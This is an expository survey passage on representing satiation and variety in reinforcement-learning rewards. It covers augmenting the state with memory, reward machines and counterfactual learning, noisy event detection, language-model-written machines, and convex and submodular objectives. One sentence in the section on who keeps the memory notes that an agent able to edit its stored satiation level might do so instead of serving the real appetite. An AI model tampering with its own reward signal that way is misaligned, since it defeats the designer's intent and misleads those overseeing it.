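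The last condition is included because two histories can have the same total value while affecting individual meals differently. Suppose that, whatever is on the menu, one history makes lunch slightly better and dinner slightly worse than the other, and the two effects cancel. The person is indifferent between the histories before lunch but not after it. If the memory merged them in the morning, it would no longer contain the difference that affects dinner.

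Haskell proves that the merged histories form the smallest memory that allows preferences to be evaluated one step at a time. Any other memory that works must distinguish all the histories that this one does. The proof covers runs of finite length and assumes, among other things, that the person's plans are consistent over time. An agent can plan with this memory alone, provided that its available choices do not depend on any further history. If a shop limits customers to three purchases, the agent has to remember how many it has made, even if the number doesn't affect anyone's tastes.

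In the music example, jazz–folk–jazz and folk–folk–jazz merge because the listener will respond identically to every later track after either one. Playlists with at least one track fall into two groups, according to the last genre. Together with the empty playlist, these groups are the three memory states in the table above.

Economists have long used a summary of this kind for habits. Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024), in *A Taste for Variety*, trace the idea to a 1988 model of "rational addiction" by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, and mention later uses in explaining business cycles and the high returns on shares. In Haskell's version, a person has a habit stock z, which consumption c changes to

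z′ = αz + (1 − α)c,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old habit that persists. In one of his examples, satisfaction depends on c − z, the amount by which consumption exceeds the habit. Take α = 0.5 and someone who is used to two cups of coffee a day and starts drinking three. The excess is 1 cup on the first day, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. If the person stops, the habit halves every day. One number thus replaces years of coffee drinking, and unlike the stock of Ávila Pires and colleagues, it gives less weight to older consumption.

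A habit stock can also serve as the memory for satiation if the designer makes the next unit worth less when the stock is high.

The smallest memory can still be large. In Liu and colleagues' model of satiation, each song has a single satiation level. With ρ = 0.5, a play k steps ago adds 0.5ᵏ to that level, so the level is a binary number whose digits record when the song played. Different histories of the same length always give different levels, so Haskell's procedure would not merge any of them. After twenty tracks, the level has more than a million possible values. However, old plays have little effect on the reward. With λ = 0.6, ignoring everything before the last ten tracks changes the song's reward by less than 0.001.

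### Is the reply trivial?

If designers may add any memory to the state, they can always make the complete history the state. The reward hypothesis is then close to trivial, as it is for history-based rewards. It also loses much of its practical value, because a state that contains the complete history never occurs twice, so the agent cannot simply reuse what it learned on an earlier visit.

Even so, memory does not repair everything. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider the goal "any negative total is equally unacceptable", under which a plan is good only if it is certain to avoid a loss. They prove that no reward over state and stock is equivalent to this goal, because the goal violates the independence axiom. A safe plan is better than a losing one, but mixing each with another losing plan produces two equally bad mixtures. The limit on expected sugar from the previous section has the same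 problem, because it applies to the average over all possible runs, and remembering the sugar in this run does not show what would have happened in the others.

The reply is also more informative if the memory has to be finite. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), the rewards that a finite automaton can represent are those that depend on history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. A reward that depends on the last genre played meets this condition, but a reward for having played exactly as many jazz tracks as folk tracks does not, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit on an endless playlist. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, weakening their fifth axiom to allow for a finite state machine in the designer's state.

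Read this way, the reply does not contradict the impossibility results. Abel and colleagues ask what a Markov reward can express in an environment whose states are fixed, while the defenders let the designer change the states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* even suggests using its algorithms for finding a suitable reward to detect when the state may be insufficient for a task. A designer who learns that no such reward exists can take this as a sign that the state needs more memory. This makes the reply convincing for ordinary satiation, where a short, fading memory is nearly enough, but it leaves open whether the agent will have access to that memory and what resources it will require.

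### Who keeps the memory

A reward can be Markov for the designer but not for the agent. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers who see the full state of an environment that the agent sees only partly. Suppose a music service calculates the reward from the last genre but does not show that genre to the agent. The designer's reward is Markov, but a memoryless agent can still do no better than choose at random. To do better, the agent has to see the last genre or reconstruct it.

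An agent can sometimes reconstruct the missing state from its history. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) proposes searching for a function that turns histories into states, with preference for functions whose states predict future rewards well. The rewards stay unchanged. In the music example, jazz sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0.4. Splitting the agent's experience by the last genre makes every reward predictable, so the search should find that the state needs to include the last genre. Neural networks with a recurrent memory can learn similar summaries without an explicit search. Both approaches require the reward to reflect the listener's satiation. If the service logs every play as an equal success, neither approach can detect satiation from the history.

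A program also cannot read a listener's real satiation directly. A music service has a record of what it has played but not of what its user heard in a shop or at a party, so its stored satiation level is an estimate that can drift from the listener's actual satiation. A different problem arises if the agent can change the stored level itself, because that may be easier than satisfying the appetite the level represents.

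### What the memory costs

Tracking a separate satiation level for every good enlarges the state space far more than remembering one genre does. With ten goods and five levels each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A world with 100 physical states would then have almost a billion states, and an eleventh good would multiply that number by five.

This count is often too high, because many combinations never occur. Suppose the agent picks one good at each step, and each good's level shows whether the agent last picked it one, two, three or four steps ago, or not recently. No two goods can then share any of the first four levels. Only 7,481 combinations are possible, including the one at the start, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the 9.8 million. The full count matters when goods recover at different speeds or the agent can have several at once.

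A neural network does not need a separate entry for every combination of satiation levels. It can take ten levels as ten numbers, just as DηN takes the stock. But it still needs training data from enough of the possible levels, and it can fail where useful data are scarce, as happened at a target of 4 in Pong. The equivalent of stock editing would help if satiation affects only the reward, because the designer could then recalculate the reward for one recorded choice at many levels. This requires a formula for how satiation changes the reward, which the designer of a real product may not have.

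The agent also has to plan with what it remembers. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study a person whose payoff from an action falls as the share of past periods spent on it rises. In one example, two actions have basic payoffs of 1 and 10, and a fatigue factor of 0.9 reduces the payoff of an action chosen every time by 90%. Someone who always takes the action with the higher immediate payoff keeps choosing the second action until it pays only 1. The best steady mix uses the second action about 55% of the time and averages 3.05 per period. Someone who plans this mix needs no more memory than the first person, but does have to consider how each choice affects later payoffs.

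Finding the best plan is difficult in this model because the person must track how often they have chosen each action, and these counts have no upper limit. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues say that planning problems with such infinite state spaces usually lack a tractable structure, so they had to develop special tools to solve this one.

*Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that builds the memory, so designers do not always have to do it by hand. The designer uses a temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, to specify which past behaviour deserves a reward. The algorithm then generates a suitable addition to the state.

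## The case for rewards with built-in memory: reward machines

State augmentation includes a person's appetite in the state, alongside facts about the world. Another approach separates the two by having the state describe only the world and giving the reward a small memory of its own. For planning, both approaches produce the same enlarged decision problem. The separation still matters for learning, because an agent that knows which part of its problem is memory can reuse its experience and needs far less of it.

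### Rewards for statements about the past

The idea goes back to the temporal logic in *Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1996 paper by Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove. The designer writes statements about the past with operators such as "previously", "once" (at some point so far) and "since". Each statement has a reward, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the rewards for the statements that are true.

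One of their formulas comes close to satiation by rewarding a goal only if it was not true in any of the last k steps. Pitis used the same rule when he rewarded play only after a long enough break. The rule is all or nothing, but combining several formulas can make the reward recover gradually. Suppose three formulas each give a reward of 1 for a meal if there was no other meal in the last one, two and three steps, respectively. The total reward for a meal is then 0 if the previous one was one step ago, 1 if it was two steps ago, 2 if it was three, and 3 after any longer gap.

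The algorithm turns such formulas into an ordinary MDP by working backwards. "No meal in the last three steps" is true now if there was no meal one step ago and "no meal in the last two steps" was true then. Repeating this produces a short list of conditions, and the algorithm records in the state which of them hold. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove called the original problem a decision process with non-Markovian reward. Their method solves it by standard planning, which requires the designer to know the probability that each action leads to each state.

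A learning agent does not know these probabilities. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the formulas with a small automaton, the reward machine, and gave the agent access to it. Usually an agent can observe the reward for a step but not how it was determined. In *Reward Machines*, the same researchers argue that there is little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since somebody has to program it anyway. Temporal logic is still useful for writing reward machines, because programs can translate its formulas into them.

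### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine reads events, such as "meal" or "coffee delivered". A labelling function L supplies them. When action a leads from state s to state s′, L(s, a, s′) is the set of events that occurred in that step. The machine has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states
- a starting state u₀
- a set F of final states, which end the task (F is empty if the task never ends)
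- a rule δᵤ that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events
- a rule δᵣ that gives each machine state its own reward function over s, a and s′

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ gives a number that depends only on the machine state and the events.

Suppose the environment is in state s, the machine is in state u, and the agent takes action a. The probability of moving to s′ and u′ is

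P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′). Neither formula refers to anything before the current step, so the pairs (s, u) are the states of an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward. The same step in the environment can earn a different reward only if the machine is in a different state. A machine with a single state can express every Markov reward and no other kind.

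### A satiation machine

A small machine can represent an appetite. Its four states are satiation levels from 0 to 3, and it starts at 0. At each step the agent either eats or waits, and "meal" is the only event.

| Level | Reward for a meal | Level after a meal | Level after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Waiting earns no reward. An agent that always eats receives 3, 2, 1 and then 0 forever. An agent that eats every other step receives 3 for each meal, which averages 1.5 per step. No plan has a higher long-run average, because every rewarded meal raises the level by one and only waiting lowers it. In the long run, at most half the steps can be rewarded meals.

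Without the machine, the designer must choose one fixed reward for a meal. If it is positive, the agent does best by eating at every step, and if it is negative, by never eating. Both policies give the eater a long-run average of 0. A reward of zero makes the agent indifferent. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* gives a similar example of a robot that makes coffee. Depending on how often people request coffee and how much it costs to make, the robot may learn to make it always or never, whether or not someone has asked for it.

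An impatient agent may not eat in moderation even when its reward is correct. Starting from level 0, the discounted value of eating every other step is V = 3/(1 − γ²). At level 1, waiting is worth γV, while eating immediately and then waiting two steps is worth 2 + γ³V. Since γV − γ³V = 3γ, waiting is better when 3γ > 2. The agent therefore eats every other step if γ is above 2/3, but takes the second helping if γ is below 2/3.

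The agent also has to observe the level. If it doesn't, and its policy has no other memory, the best it can do is eat at random about 41% of the time, which earns an average reward of only about 0.79 per step.

### Learning about four levels from one meal

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. With a reward machine, the agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) for every environment state, machine state and action. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

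q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′)].

The maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the move.

This version treats (s, u) like any other state and ignores what the agent knows about the machine. *Reward Machines* improves on it with a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes s′.
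2. The labelling function lists the events that occurred.
3. For every machine state, including those the machine was not in, the program looks up what reward the same step would have earned and which machine state would have come next.
4. The program updates the estimate for each machine state as though the agent had really been there.

Suppose the agent eats its first meal at level 0, with all estimates at zero and α = 0.5. Plain Q-learning raises the value of eating at level 0 to 1.5 and updates no other level. CRM also raises the value of eating to 1 at level 1 and to 0.5 at level 2, and correctly leaves it at 0 at level 3. The agent has therefore learned that a fourth meal in a row would be worthless before ever eating one. The stock editing that Ávila Pires and colleagues needed for Pong works on the same principle.

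When CRM stores its estimates in a table, it finds an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The imagined experiences do not bias it, because an action leads from s to s′ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in. Appetite could change those probabilities, for example if a person walks more slowly when full. The designer would then have to include satiation in the environment's state, because it affects transitions as well as reward.

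CRM also needs more computation, since it makes one update for each machine state. Ten goods with five satiation levels each would require almost ten million updates per step, so the program would have to sample them.

### The original experiments

The researchers compared CRM with ordinary learning over pairs of environment and machine states. Both agents therefore had the necessary memory, but only the CRM agent used its knowledge of the machine.

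In a small office grid, the agent had four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without stepping on a decoration. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. In a grid based on the game Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes tools, rewards are rarer and the gap was much larger. CRM also did best in a continuous world where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

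The difference was clearest with a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. It had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and received a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. CRM averaged nine laps by the end of training. An agent with the same memory but no counterfactual experience did no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

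A hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each change of machine state, completed about six laps. Each skill is trained only to reach the next turning point, so the robot arrives at full speed and overshoots, while the CRM agent slows down in advance. This shortsightedness would also be a problem for satiation, where a good decision about one meal depends on its effect on later ones.

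CRM has little advantage when the imagined experiences contain no rewards. In a second robot task, the agent had to pass a chain of points and was rewarded only at the end. The hierarchical method reached the end in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took about 120 in some runs. CRM suits the satiation machine better because it can learn about all four levels from a single meal.

### A guarantee on the amount of experience

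The convergence result for CRM does not limit how long learning can take. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) gives a bound. It starts from R-Max, an algorithm that assumes every untried action leads to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore explores until it has tried each action in each state often enough to know the action's effects. With a reward machine, ordinary R-Max has to repeat this exploration for every machine state, even though the office floor plan is the same before and after the agent gets coffee.

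Their algorithm, QR-Max, learns the environment and the machine separately. Let |S|, |A| and |Q| be the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states. The number of observations needed before everything is known falls from |S||Q||A|m to

K = |S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q,

where m, m_E and m_Q are the observations required for each item. One is enough for the machine, since its rules involve no chance. With 100 environment states, four actions, four machine states and the 39 observations per environment item that Trapasso and colleagues used, R-Max needs 62,400 observations and QR-Max needs 16,000. With sixteen machine states, the numbers are 249,600 and 17,200.

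The guarantee has the form known as "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one is at most of the order

(HK/p) log(K/δ).

H is the number of steps ahead that matter after discounting, and p is ε(1 − γ) divided by twice the largest possible reward.

The experiments used grid worlds based partly on the office grid. This table shows the average number of training steps over ten runs before the policy was as good as the optimal one. QR-Max is given the current machine state but has to learn the machine's rules, while QR-MaxRM and the 2018 algorithm, QRM, are given the rules.

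| Map | R-Max | QRM | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 × 9 office | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| 15 × 15 maze | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

QRM did so badly in the maze because it spent most of its training settling for the nearer of two coffee machines, which led to a reward of 1. The other led to a reward of 1,000. Trapasso and colleagues report an advantage over R-Max of one to two orders of magnitude. QR-MaxRM needed 12 to 87 times fewer steps than R-Max, which fits that range better than QR-Max's 3 to 11 times fewer.

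The bound limits only how much experience the agent needs. The agent still has to plan over every pair of environment state and machine state, so planning with a machine that tracks many appetites takes a lot of computation.

### Counts without a limit

Some preferences, such as wanting exactly as many jazz tracks as folk tracks, can't be represented by any finite automaton, so researchers have proposed machines with larger memories. Counting reward automata, for example, add counters. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pushdown automata, which have a stack that can grow without limit but can be accessed only at the top. The machine can compare two genres by adding an item to the stack for each surplus track and removing one as the other genre catches up. Keeping three genres equal requires two independent counts, which a single stack can't maintain.

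Satiation seldom needs unlimited counting, because consumption from long ago matters little. In the example based on Liu and colleagues' model, remembering which of the last ten tracks were the song was nearly enough, and this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states. Unlimited counting matters for lifetime quotas and exact balance.

### When the machine misses a meal

A single mistake by the labelling function can have a lasting effect, as the satiation machine shows. Suppose a sensor fails to register a meal. The eater is now at level 1, but the machine is still at level 0, so the agent serves another meal immediately and then goes back to serving one every other step. From then on, the eater's level alternates between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. Each meal is worth 2 to the eater, but the machine gives the agent a reward of 3, so the agent can't detect the error from its rewards. If the sensor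 misses another meal, the value of each meal to the eater falls to 1. A false alarm does less harm, because the agent waits two steps too long and then the eater and the machine are both at level 0 again.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) has the agent keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. In the paper's office example, when the agent moves onto the coffee machine's square and the detector reports coffee, the agent assigns a 65% probability to having the coffee and 35% to still needing it. With the satiation machine, such an agent could allow for the eater being fuller than recorded and occasionally wait an extra step.

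Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine from the unreliable event records. It looks for a simple machine that explains most of the runs and may leave doubtful runs unexplained. In the coffee task it did as well as an agent with a perfect hand-written machine, even when the detector for the first event was only 80% reliable. A method that treated every detection as correct did well without noise but much worse with it. A neural network with recurrent memory and no reward machine never solved the task consistently.

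When detections were 80% reliable, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but its performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. If each detection is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only 33% of the time, so the agent rarely sees a successful run without a detection error. In another test, Parac and colleagues trained their detectors on 1,000 random episodes. Even the agent with the perfect reward machine then fell short of the best performance, so the detectors were what limited it.

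### Learning the machine from experience

To write a reward machine by hand, a designer must know its states, events and rewards. Researchers have removed these requirements one at a time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses machines that need no labelling function because they test the environment's raw state with formulas such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". The method can also learn the machine, starting from one with a single state. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the program stores the run as a counterexample and searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs.

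This procedure could recover the satiation machine if the raw state shows whether the agent is eating. Two meals in a row with rewards of 3 and 2 rule out a one-state machine. Four in a row with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 rule out every machine with fewer than four states, since the same event has to produce four different rewards. Runs that include waiting then show how the levels fall. Krug and Neider prove that the method eventually finds a machine with the right rewards if the agent sees every possible sequence of states infinitely often and the designer supplies suitable formulas. The version that uses neural networks to learn a policy has no guarantee of finding an optimal policy.

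Real enjoyment also varies for reasons other than satiation. If the second meal gives a reward of 2.1 one day and 1.8 the next, a method that must match rewards exactly either finds no machine that fits or produces a huge one that fits the noise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. An observed reward fits the machine if it lies within a known distance of the predicted average. Two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policies, so the agent doesn't need to learn the exact distributions.

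The method requires that noise in one reward does not hide another. It can fail if one reward varies between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1, because every value of the first could have come from the second. Meals whose value varies by the same amount at every satiation level meet the requirement. Corazza and colleagues report that the method did better in two case studies than methods that ignore noise or try to average it out.

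Rewards may not be available, for example when a program only watches how somebody behaves. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the machine's memory from behaviour alone. If an agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have left the machine in different states. For example, somebody might walk past the fridge after lunch but open it in the evening.

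Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S|u² steps are enough, where u is the largest number of machine states considered. For a 12 × 9 office and four machine states, that is 108 × 16 = 1,728 steps. The result assumes that the observer knows exactly how likely each action is after each history. With a real person, the observer would have to estimate these probabilities from repeated examples, but long histories rarely repeat. To reduce this burden, they also let the program choose which histories to extend.

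### Machines written by a language model

A designer may be able to describe a task in words but not to write an automaton for it. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert the description into a reward machine, and a model that interprets images to detect the events. The language model wrote a machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six machines were malformed. When the language model was given a list of the right events, it succeeded in all 120 attempts.

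The researchers then trained agents in three simulated worlds. They used the expert-written machines, so the success rates reflect how well the image model detects events but do not test the complete path from a sentence to a trained agent. Agents with reward machines beat every alternative without them on every task. When the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly in that order, it completed as many rounds as an agent with perfect event labels, while the best alternative completed 34% as many. The weakest result came from a robot that had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% when it had perfect labels, because the image model was poor at recognising that the drawer and window were closed.

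A separate test shows why the memory helps. The researchers had the image model estimate progress from shuffled pictures of an agent that had to reach a triangle and then a circle. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, so that each picture showed which ones the agent had already reached, and to 0.99 when the researchers split the run at the triangle and had the model estimate progress in each part separately.

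None of these studies trains an agent on satiation. Their machines track progress through sequences, loops, choices of order and safety rules. In one task from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the agent had to pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball. It succeeded 93% of the time, but it alternated because the task required it. The cheetah robot received the same reward for its ninth lap as for its first. The 1996 formula that rewards a goal only after a long enough gap comes closest to describing an appetite, and *Rewarding Behaviors* gives it as an example of what the logic can express.

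The same algorithms should work on a satiation machine, because mathematically it is an ordinary reward machine. But a satiation machine is harder to write than one for a task sequence. "Ball, then box, then ball" contains everything the language model needs to build the machine. "I enjoy a meal less if I have just eaten" leaves out how much less, and how quickly the appetite returns. If meals give rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 at the four levels, the agent should eat every other step. If the rewards are 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, the description of the meals is still true, but eating at every step averages 2.7 per step in the long run and eating every other step only 1.5. The right numbers have to come from the eater's own reactions.

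## The case for scoring the whole run instead of each step

A satiation machine needs a reward for every meal at every level of fullness. Some researchers would rather not assign rewards to single steps at all. They point out that variety is a property of a collection, such as a week of dinners, and not of a single dinner, track or chatbot answer. The objective should therefore be a function of the whole run.

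Scoring the whole run takes two main forms. Convex reinforcement learning scores how often the agent visits each state. Submodular reinforcement learning scores the collection of visits in a run, and a repeat visit adds less than the first.

### Scores based on visit frequencies

The basic quantity is the occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as

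d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The ordinary return is proportional to the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, as in Miura's account of Markov rewards. Convex reinforcement learning replaces this sum with a curved function F(d), which is concave if the agent maximises it and convex if the agent minimises it. General-utility reinforcement learning also allows other functions. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers four kinds of objective: ordinary costs, even exploration, imitation of a given behaviour, and combinations of several costs.

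The standard measure of how evenly an agent explores is entropy, H = −Σ d ln d. For the music agent, which chooses between jazz and folk, H is 0 if it plays only jazz, 0.50 if it plays 80% jazz, and 0.69 if it plays both equally.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that a fixed Markov reward cannot always reproduce such an objective. In the music agent's world, at least one of "always jazz" and "always folk" is optimal under any such reward, and both have an entropy of 0.

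The reward can do the job if it changes during training. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build up a mixture of policies by repeating four steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to the amount by which slightly more visits would raise the score. For entropy this is −ln d(s), plus a constant.
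3. Use an ordinary planning algorithm to find a good policy for these rewards.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight.

When the method is applied to genres, a mixture with 80% jazz gives a reward of 0.22 for jazz and 1.61 for folk, so the next policy plays only folk. The rewards change between rounds of training but stay fixed during a run, so this only resembles satiation. For smooth scores, getting within ε of the best score takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states. Entropy is not smooth near zero, and its bound grows with the number of states.

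Zahavy and colleagues generalise the method to a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other learns to maximise them. After K rounds, the average of the learner's policies scores within about 1/√K of the best possible.

The mixture maximizes entropy averaged over all runs, but a single run may have no variety. The agent draws one policy at the start of each run and follows it to the end, so half the listeners may hear only jazz and the other half only folk. The same loophole appeared earlier, when an agent balanced apples and bananas by tossing a single coin at the start.

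### One run or the average of many

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, close this loophole by scoring each run separately and then averaging the scores, which replaces F(E[d]) with E[F(d)]. The two are equal for ordinary returns, because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums. For a concave F such as entropy, E[F(d)] can be lower than F(E[d]).

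A playlist of two tracks shows how large the difference can be:

| How the agent chooses | Entropy of the average playlist | Average entropy of each playlist |
|---|---|---|
| Toss one coin and play that genre twice | 0.69 | 0 |
| Toss a new coin for each track | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Toss a coin, then switch genre | 0.69 | 0.69 |

To switch genre, the agent has to remember its first track, and only the last column gives it credit for the resulting variety.

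In one experiment by Mutti and colleagues, an agent had six steps to explore three states. The policy that was optimal for single runs used its memory and visited the states equally often every time. The policy that was optimal for the average chose at random in all three states, so some of its runs were uneven. The researchers also prove that the loss from optimising the wrong score shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n when the score covers n runs together. This loss matters most when there is only one run, as when a robot trained in simulation is deployed in the real world.

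Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) show in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that some deterministic policy with access to the full history always achieves the best expected single-run entropy. A policy without that history does worse wherever it has to randomise to do its best. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If it tosses a fair coin each time it is in the middle, it enters the same room twice in half its runs. An agent that remembers which room it entered first goes to the other one next.

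Single-run scores also help with Alice's problem from the section on Markov rewards. She can rank apple-then-banana above apple-then-apple because the score depends on what happened in that particular run. However, Mutti and colleagues note that single-run scores can express fewer rankings of policies than scores of the average over runs can.

They also suggested that the difference between the two scores fades when runs never end. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the difference can persist. Discounting is one reason. With γ = 0.9, the first ten tracks carry 65% of the total weight, so an early streak of jazz still affects the score however long the playlist gets.

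The distinction is easy to miss in newer work. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) covers any differentiable function of a policy's expected visit frequencies, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* also uses expected frequencies. These objectives are very flexible, but an agent can still score well on them even if each run is monotonous.

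### Repeat visits that add less

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, score individual runs from the outset. Their score F applies to a set of visits and has to be submodular, which is a precise form of diminishing returns. If A is a subset of B, and v is a visit in neither, then

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

This means that a visit adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains the small one. They also require F to be monotone, so an extra visit never lowers the score.

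Take a drone above a row of six cells. From each position it photographs the cell below and the cells on either side, and its score is the number of different cells photographed. The value of visiting cell 3 depends on where the drone has already been:

| Earlier visits | New cells photographed from cell 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Cell 2 | 1 |
| Cells 2 and 5 | 0 |

If the designer instead gives a fixed reward of 3 for each visit to cell 2, the drone can earn 12 in four steps by hovering there, even though it photographs only three cells. With the submodular score, hovering earns 3 in total, while flying over cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 earns 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6.

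At each step, the learning algorithm, SubPO, rewards the agent for the gain in F. These gains add up to the score of the whole run, as changes in utility did in Bowling and colleagues' construction. SubPO then adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if large gains tend to follow them.

Prajapat and colleagues compared agents trained with SubPO to agents that received the same reward every time they visited a place. In a simulation based on gorilla nests in a Cameroonian sanctuary, a drone with fixed rewards got stuck over an area with many nests, while one trained with SubPO covered more of the important ground. With fixed rewards, a simulated four-legged robot learned to stand still and a racing car barely left the start. With SubPO, the robot learned to explore and the car learned to drive round a 13-turn track.

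Most of these agents had no memory of where they had been, although their rewards depended on it. They often did well enough without it, but in a building with two rooms, the memoryless agent explored mainly one room, while an agent with access to its history learned to explore both. In principle, a clock would have been enough, because nothing in that building happened by chance and the agent could have planned to change rooms halfway through, but the memoryless agent didn't learn to do this.

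In another experiment, closer to appetite, an agent collected bananas, apples, strawberries and watermelons, and got no more reward for each kind once it had enough of it. Its moves failed 10% of the time, so it could not rely on a fixed plan. The version with memory did slightly better than the one without.

### What the algorithms can guarantee

These results are encouraging because the general problem is very hard. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score. The guaranteed fraction has to shrink almost as fast as 1/log(OPT), where OPT is the best score, even if the outcome of every action is certain. The hard part is finding a good route, because the most valuable places may be far apart.

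Better guarantees exist in two special cases. In one, the agent can jump from any state to almost any other, with a small chance of landing in the wrong place, and a suitable algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best score. This case leaves out most of the difficulty of planning a route.

The other guarantee depends on the curvature c, the largest fraction of a visit's original value that earlier visits can take away. SubPO achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best score when it stores its policy in a table. If a repeated meal always keeps at least 40% of its value, c is at most 0.6 and the guarantee is at least 40%. But if satiation can make a meal worthless, c is 1 and the guarantee is zero.

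Research on submodular rewards is still limited. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) reduces the number of states the agent has to consider. A survey, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), describes a 2024 method that turns the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The method also handles scores in which visits increase each other's value, again with guarantees that depend on curvature.

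### Losing the Bellman equation

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This works because rewards already received do not affect the best way to continue. They do when the agent is scored on entropy. After four jazz tracks the music agent should play folk, and after four folk tracks it should play jazz, even though it is in the same state both times.

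Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, make the equation hold again by including a running tally of visits in the state. The tally is similar to the stock of Ávila Pires and colleagues, but it keeps a separate total for each state-action pair. With the tally included, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and the agent receives its score on the last step.

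With γ = 0.5, for example, every sequence of tracks produces a different tally, so the repair has the same drawbacks as putting the full history in the state. A score at the end also makes credit assignment harder, because it does not show which of a hundred tracks was the mistake. SubPO reduces this problem by crediting each action only with the gains that come after it.

Even with a complete model of the world, finding the best plan can be intractable. Santos and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by translating into it the classic puzzle of whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. The agent passes the numbers one by one and includes or skips each. Its penalty is the squared distance between its total and the target, so the penalty can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. This penalty is smooth and convex, so a scoring function with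 those properties doesn't guarantee that planning is tractable.

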